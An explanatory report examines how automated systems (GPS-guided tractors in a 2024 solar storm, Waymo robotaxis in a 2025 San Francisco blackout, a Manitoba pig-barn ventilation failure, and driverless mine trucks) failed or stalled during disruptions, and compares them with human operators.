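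During the May 10 GPS outage, tractors lurched back and forth, and drivers took the wheel or stopped, according to *Powerful solar storms are a nightmare for farmers*. Kevin Kenney, a Nebraska farmer, told 404 Media that all the tractors were sitting shut down at the ends of the field. Some farmers steered by hand and kept planting, but their rows were crooked, and their planters could no longer automatically shut off rows over ground already seeded. Others had no good way to steer. Griffin (2024) explains in *How Will the GPS Outage on May 10 Affect US Farm Profitability?* that satellite guidance let manufacturers build wider planters without the physical markers that once showed drivers where to make the next pass.

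The best-known figure for the damage, more than $500 million, comes from a model. Griffin and colleagues had no count of idle planters, so they estimated the cost of a four-hour stop. An Illinois farm with a 12-row planter would have to plant about 64 acres later. Planting them one week late would cost the farm $2,066, and three weeks late, $12,394. Across 12 states, the estimates run from $69.6 million to $1.7 billion.

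The solar storm certainly stopped planters, but the size of the loss is very uncertain. In one scenario, the estimated loss is $565 million if a quarter of the farms with satellite guidance stopped 16-row planters and planted the missed acres three weeks late, but $94 million if the delay was one week. In AgWeb's *Solar Storms Knocked Connected Machines Offline*, Curt Covington of the farm lender AgAmerica said he knew of scattered delays but no major disruption.

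The response since then has mostly been advice. DTN's *Severe Solar Storm Impact Expected* (2025) recommended that farmers sign up for storm alerts, keep a local copy of their data, and check whether their receivers use two frequencies, which makes the receivers less vulnerable. Griffin and colleagues doubt that warnings would prevent much loss, because farmers already plant as fast as they can in May. They think a live map of the disturbance would at least save farmers from looking for faults in working equipment. According to Gizmodo, another storm in November 2025 caused errors of more than 10 metres across the United States, but it came outside the farming season.

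A driverless tractor that pauses when positioning accuracy drops, as OutRun does, could have stopped safely that afternoon if its receiver had detected the error. It would then have stood still until the signal recovered, because nobody was in the cab to steer.

### Waymo cars in a San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for an answer. Waymo (2026) described what happened in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service.

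- **Noon:** The first traffic lights fail. For several hours, the cars cross dark intersections without notable trouble.
- **3 p.m.:** Waymo begins to call cars back because its own facilities have lost power.
- **5 p.m.:** Confirmation requests rise far above normal. Replies slow down, and some cars stand waiting at intersections.
- **5:55 p.m.:** Waymo suspends the service and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.
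- **The next day:** Service resumes, except where the power is still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each, totaling at least 53 hours. Some of these stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority counts at least 63 retrievals. It also writes that over 1,500 taxis stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars.

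Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at one of them, the cars made at least three-quarters of the crossings without a two-minute wait. The fleet still got into trouble because the remaining requests all went to the same remote staff, faster than they could answer. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages.

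The backlog also made it harder for people in the street to get help. Waymo told city supervisors at a March 2026 hearing that the surge had slowed its hotline for police and firefighters, and the Transportation Authority reports that one response took almost an hour. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation where the outage began. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) includes a video shown at the same hearing, where a supervisor pointed out fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

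Waymo's filing gives a milder account than the city's. In it, the company mentions two cars that emergency workers had to move and declines to speculate about other effects on them. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative had told the commission three weeks before the filing that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The city's account is more useful for judging the harm, though Waymo's logs are better for working out the cause.

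Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let it respond sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. This shortens the queue, but the cars then cross more dark intersections without a person checking. Whether that is safer depends on how often the remote staff used to catch mistakes, which Waymo did not disclose in its filing. At the March hearing, the company also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would increase its capacity.

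Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need rules for remote assistance. Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that the San Francisco blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking. In May 2026, the commission's staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion to more of California. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that such objections belong in the rulemaking or with the state's motor vehicle department, which oversees road safety. The approval means that Waymo's passenger safety plan meets the existing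 requirements, but it does not mean that the fleet has passed a test of how it would handle another blackout.

### Two thousand pigs in Manitoba

Late on 24 April 2022, a storm cut power to a pig farm near Kola, in Manitoba, Canada. The backup generator and the system meant to alert staff by phone both failed. Closed highways and dangerous driving conditions kept employees away. About 2,000 pigs died, according to Manitoba Co-operator's *"Perfect storm" power outage results in 2,000 pig deaths* (2022). Pork Business' *Thousands Of Pigs Killed During Power Outages From Canadian Storm* reports that nearly 5,000 electricity customers in the region lost power from about 10 p.m. until noon the next day.

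The barn could have failed in this way with or without an AI system, because any controller, however capable, would have needed electricity to run the fans and a working phone link to send an alert.

Cam Dahl of the industry association Manitoba Pork called the event a "perfect storm" and, as far as he knew, an accident rather than a failure by people. At least two of the failures had the same cause, since the weather both cut the power and closed the roads, so they were less of a coincidence than the phrase suggests. The generator and the alarm may also have failed for related reasons. The province's chief veterinary office investigated but would not release details, according to Swine Web's *Thousands of pigs die after April storm knocked out power*. The farm's owner, HyLife, and Manitoba Pork promised to review their practices. Without the investigation's findings, other farmers can't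 tell whether they should buy a second generator, test their current one more often or move the alarm to a separate battery.

ARIA, a French government database of accidents, records a smaller case with the same pattern. A thunderstorm cut the power to a pig house, and the ventilation stopped. The openings that should have automatically let in air did not work, and the 234 pigs suffocated.

A generator protects animals only when the fans have lost power. In July 2026, police in Nova Scotia began investigating a suspected break-in at a poultry barn where someone had apparently switched off the ventilation. *10,000 Chickens Die After Break-In at Nova Scotia Poultry Barn* (2026) reports that about 10,000 chickens died. A generator would not have helped, because the power had not failed. A separate temperature alarm could have detected the problem whether a storm, a software fault or an intruder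 had stopped the fans.

### Mine trucks that started again

Mine regulators have investigated accidents and near misses with driverless vehicles in detail. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes how two haul trucks restarted after a stop and nearly harmed two people.

1. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped.
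2. Staff believed that the trucks had lost their connection and could not restart by themselves. They sent two operators to drive them manually.
3. The trucks were in fact still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost communication, and the control system was keeping a protective zone around those vehicles.
4. Staff deactivated the disconnected vehicles in the system. When they removed the last one, its protective zone disappeared, and the trucks resumed their previous command just as the operators were about to board.
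5. Each truck sounded its horn twice before moving. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks stopped safely, and the danger came from the recovery. The trucks were in "exception" mode, a temporary hold that ends when its cause disappears. They should have been in "suspended" mode, which makes them safe to approach. Lights on the trucks showed which mode they were in, but the operators did not look at them. WorkSafe WA also lists causes more closely related to the design: staff could override a critical safety function, the network had little redundancy, and the trucks did not detect a person about to board. Earlier communication faults may also have made the operators less careful.

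The same thing could happen to a farmer who walks up to a stopped Deere tractor just before the dust clears. An external switch that locks the drive would protect even a farmer who guessed wrong about the software.

Another Western Australian accident happened because the software's map did not match the ground. A control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn at an intersection that existed in the control system but had no signs or markings. A water truck with a driver was coming the other way. The driverless truck detected it but was travelling at about 40 kilometres per hour and could not stop in time. The water truck's driver had minor injuries, according to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. A screen in the water truck could show the other truck's path, but the driver was not fully aware of it.

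Braking can be hazardous too. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) lists an empty driverless truck that made an emergency stop at 54 kilometres per hour and left its lane. *BHP blames heavy rains for autonomous trucks crash* reports that two driverless trucks lost traction after heavy rain and collided at BHP's Jimblebar mine in March 2019. Nobody was hurt. According to Fully Loaded, the regulator ordered the mine to put adequate controls in place until the investigation was complete.

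The clearest record of physical changes comes from the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales, where a semi-autonomous bulldozer hit an excavator. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* covers the accident. Mining Monthly reports that the mine then installed a system that automatically stops machines when they get too close, added an aerial camera and increased the distance between machines. These measures still work when an operator misunderstands what a machine is about to do.

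### Known triggers, unexpected consequences

| Event | Was the trigger foreseen? | Was stopping safe? | Did the backup share the cause? | Were enough people free to help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | Yes, experts had warned of it | Yes, but it cost planting time | Partly; some corrections failed, but hand steering still worked | Yes, drivers were in the cabs |
| San Francisco power cut | Yes, on a smaller scale | No, cars blocked streets | Yes; the outage overloaded the remote staff | No |
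| Manitoba pig barn | Yes, farms had to plan for power failures | No, the animals needed air | Probably, at least in part | No, the roads were closed |
| Western Australian trucks | Yes, the trucks had a rule for it | Yes, until they restarted | No, the operators could still reach the trucks | Yes, but they misjudged the trucks' state |

None of these incidents began with a new kind of failure. Waymo's cars already had a procedure for dark traffic lights, although the company's phrase "novel challenge" is a fair description of the outage's scale. In each case, the designers or operators had prepared for the first failure but not for how far it would spread or what people would have to do next. Better image recognition could have reduced Waymo's requests, but it would not have helped the pigs or the mine operators.

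An operator can look for such weaknesses with a drill. A farm that already tests its generator could also cut the main power to a barn while staff stand by, and check that the alarm reaches someone. A fleet's owner could have every machine send a request within the same ten minutes and measure how long the last one waits for a reply. Neither drill requires predicting what will cause the next outage.

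These cases can't show how often such failures happen. Regulators don't write reports about the many nights when a generator starts as it should, and WorkSafe WA does not say how many hours driverless trucks had worked without a similar incident. Other records can sometimes show how often the triggering event occurs. Griffin and colleagues counted 14 days since May 2000 with a magnetic disturbance close to the top of the scale. None of them fell in the unusually quiet solar cycle during which much of the country adopted satellite guidance. Farmers could therefore go a decade without serious trouble and wrongly conclude that solar storms did not threaten the technology.

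### Would people have done better?

People also make mistakes in emergencies, so a machine's failure counts against automation only if people would have coped better. In the solar storm, which offers the best comparison, Griffin expected farms without satellite guidance to see a negligible difference in yield and revenue, while farms that depended on it could lose four hours of planting. But those farms had also benefited from guidance the rest of the year. An earlier study that Griffin cites valued automatic guidance at $3 to $12 an acre. On a 2,000-acre farm that is $6,000 to $24,000, compared with a modelled loss of $2,066 to $12,394 for the Illinois farm in the storm. Guidance can therefore be worth having even if it occasionally fails at the worst time.

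Human drivers in San Francisco faced the same dark traffic lights. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. The driver could decide to do this without joining a queue for confirmation. But people did not cope well everywhere, as police had to direct traffic at some intersections and the city advised residents to stay at home. One Uber trip is not enough for a fair comparison, which would require the number of blockages and crashes per mile that evening for both human drivers and Waymos.

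The mine accidents do not clearly show that either people or automated systems are safer. In WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214*, supervisors in a light vehicle assumed that a single-lane area was clear after one haul truck had passed. They drove in without following the entry procedure and collided with another truck on the way out. The report does not attribute the accident to any automated system. The supervisors misread the situation much as the operators near the driverless trucks did, but those operators could also fail to anticipate that a parked truck would start by itself.

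Some human drivers may be bad at the job, but they don't all have to wait for the same office to respond, which matters more in a widespread outage than on an ordinary day. During the May 2024 storm, most tractors still had someone in the cab. A farm that replaces its drivers with one remote supervisor saves their wages all year, but in the next storm it will have only one person to move every stopped machine. Even if that person reaches a tractor quickly, it may be pulling a planter too wide to steer by eye.
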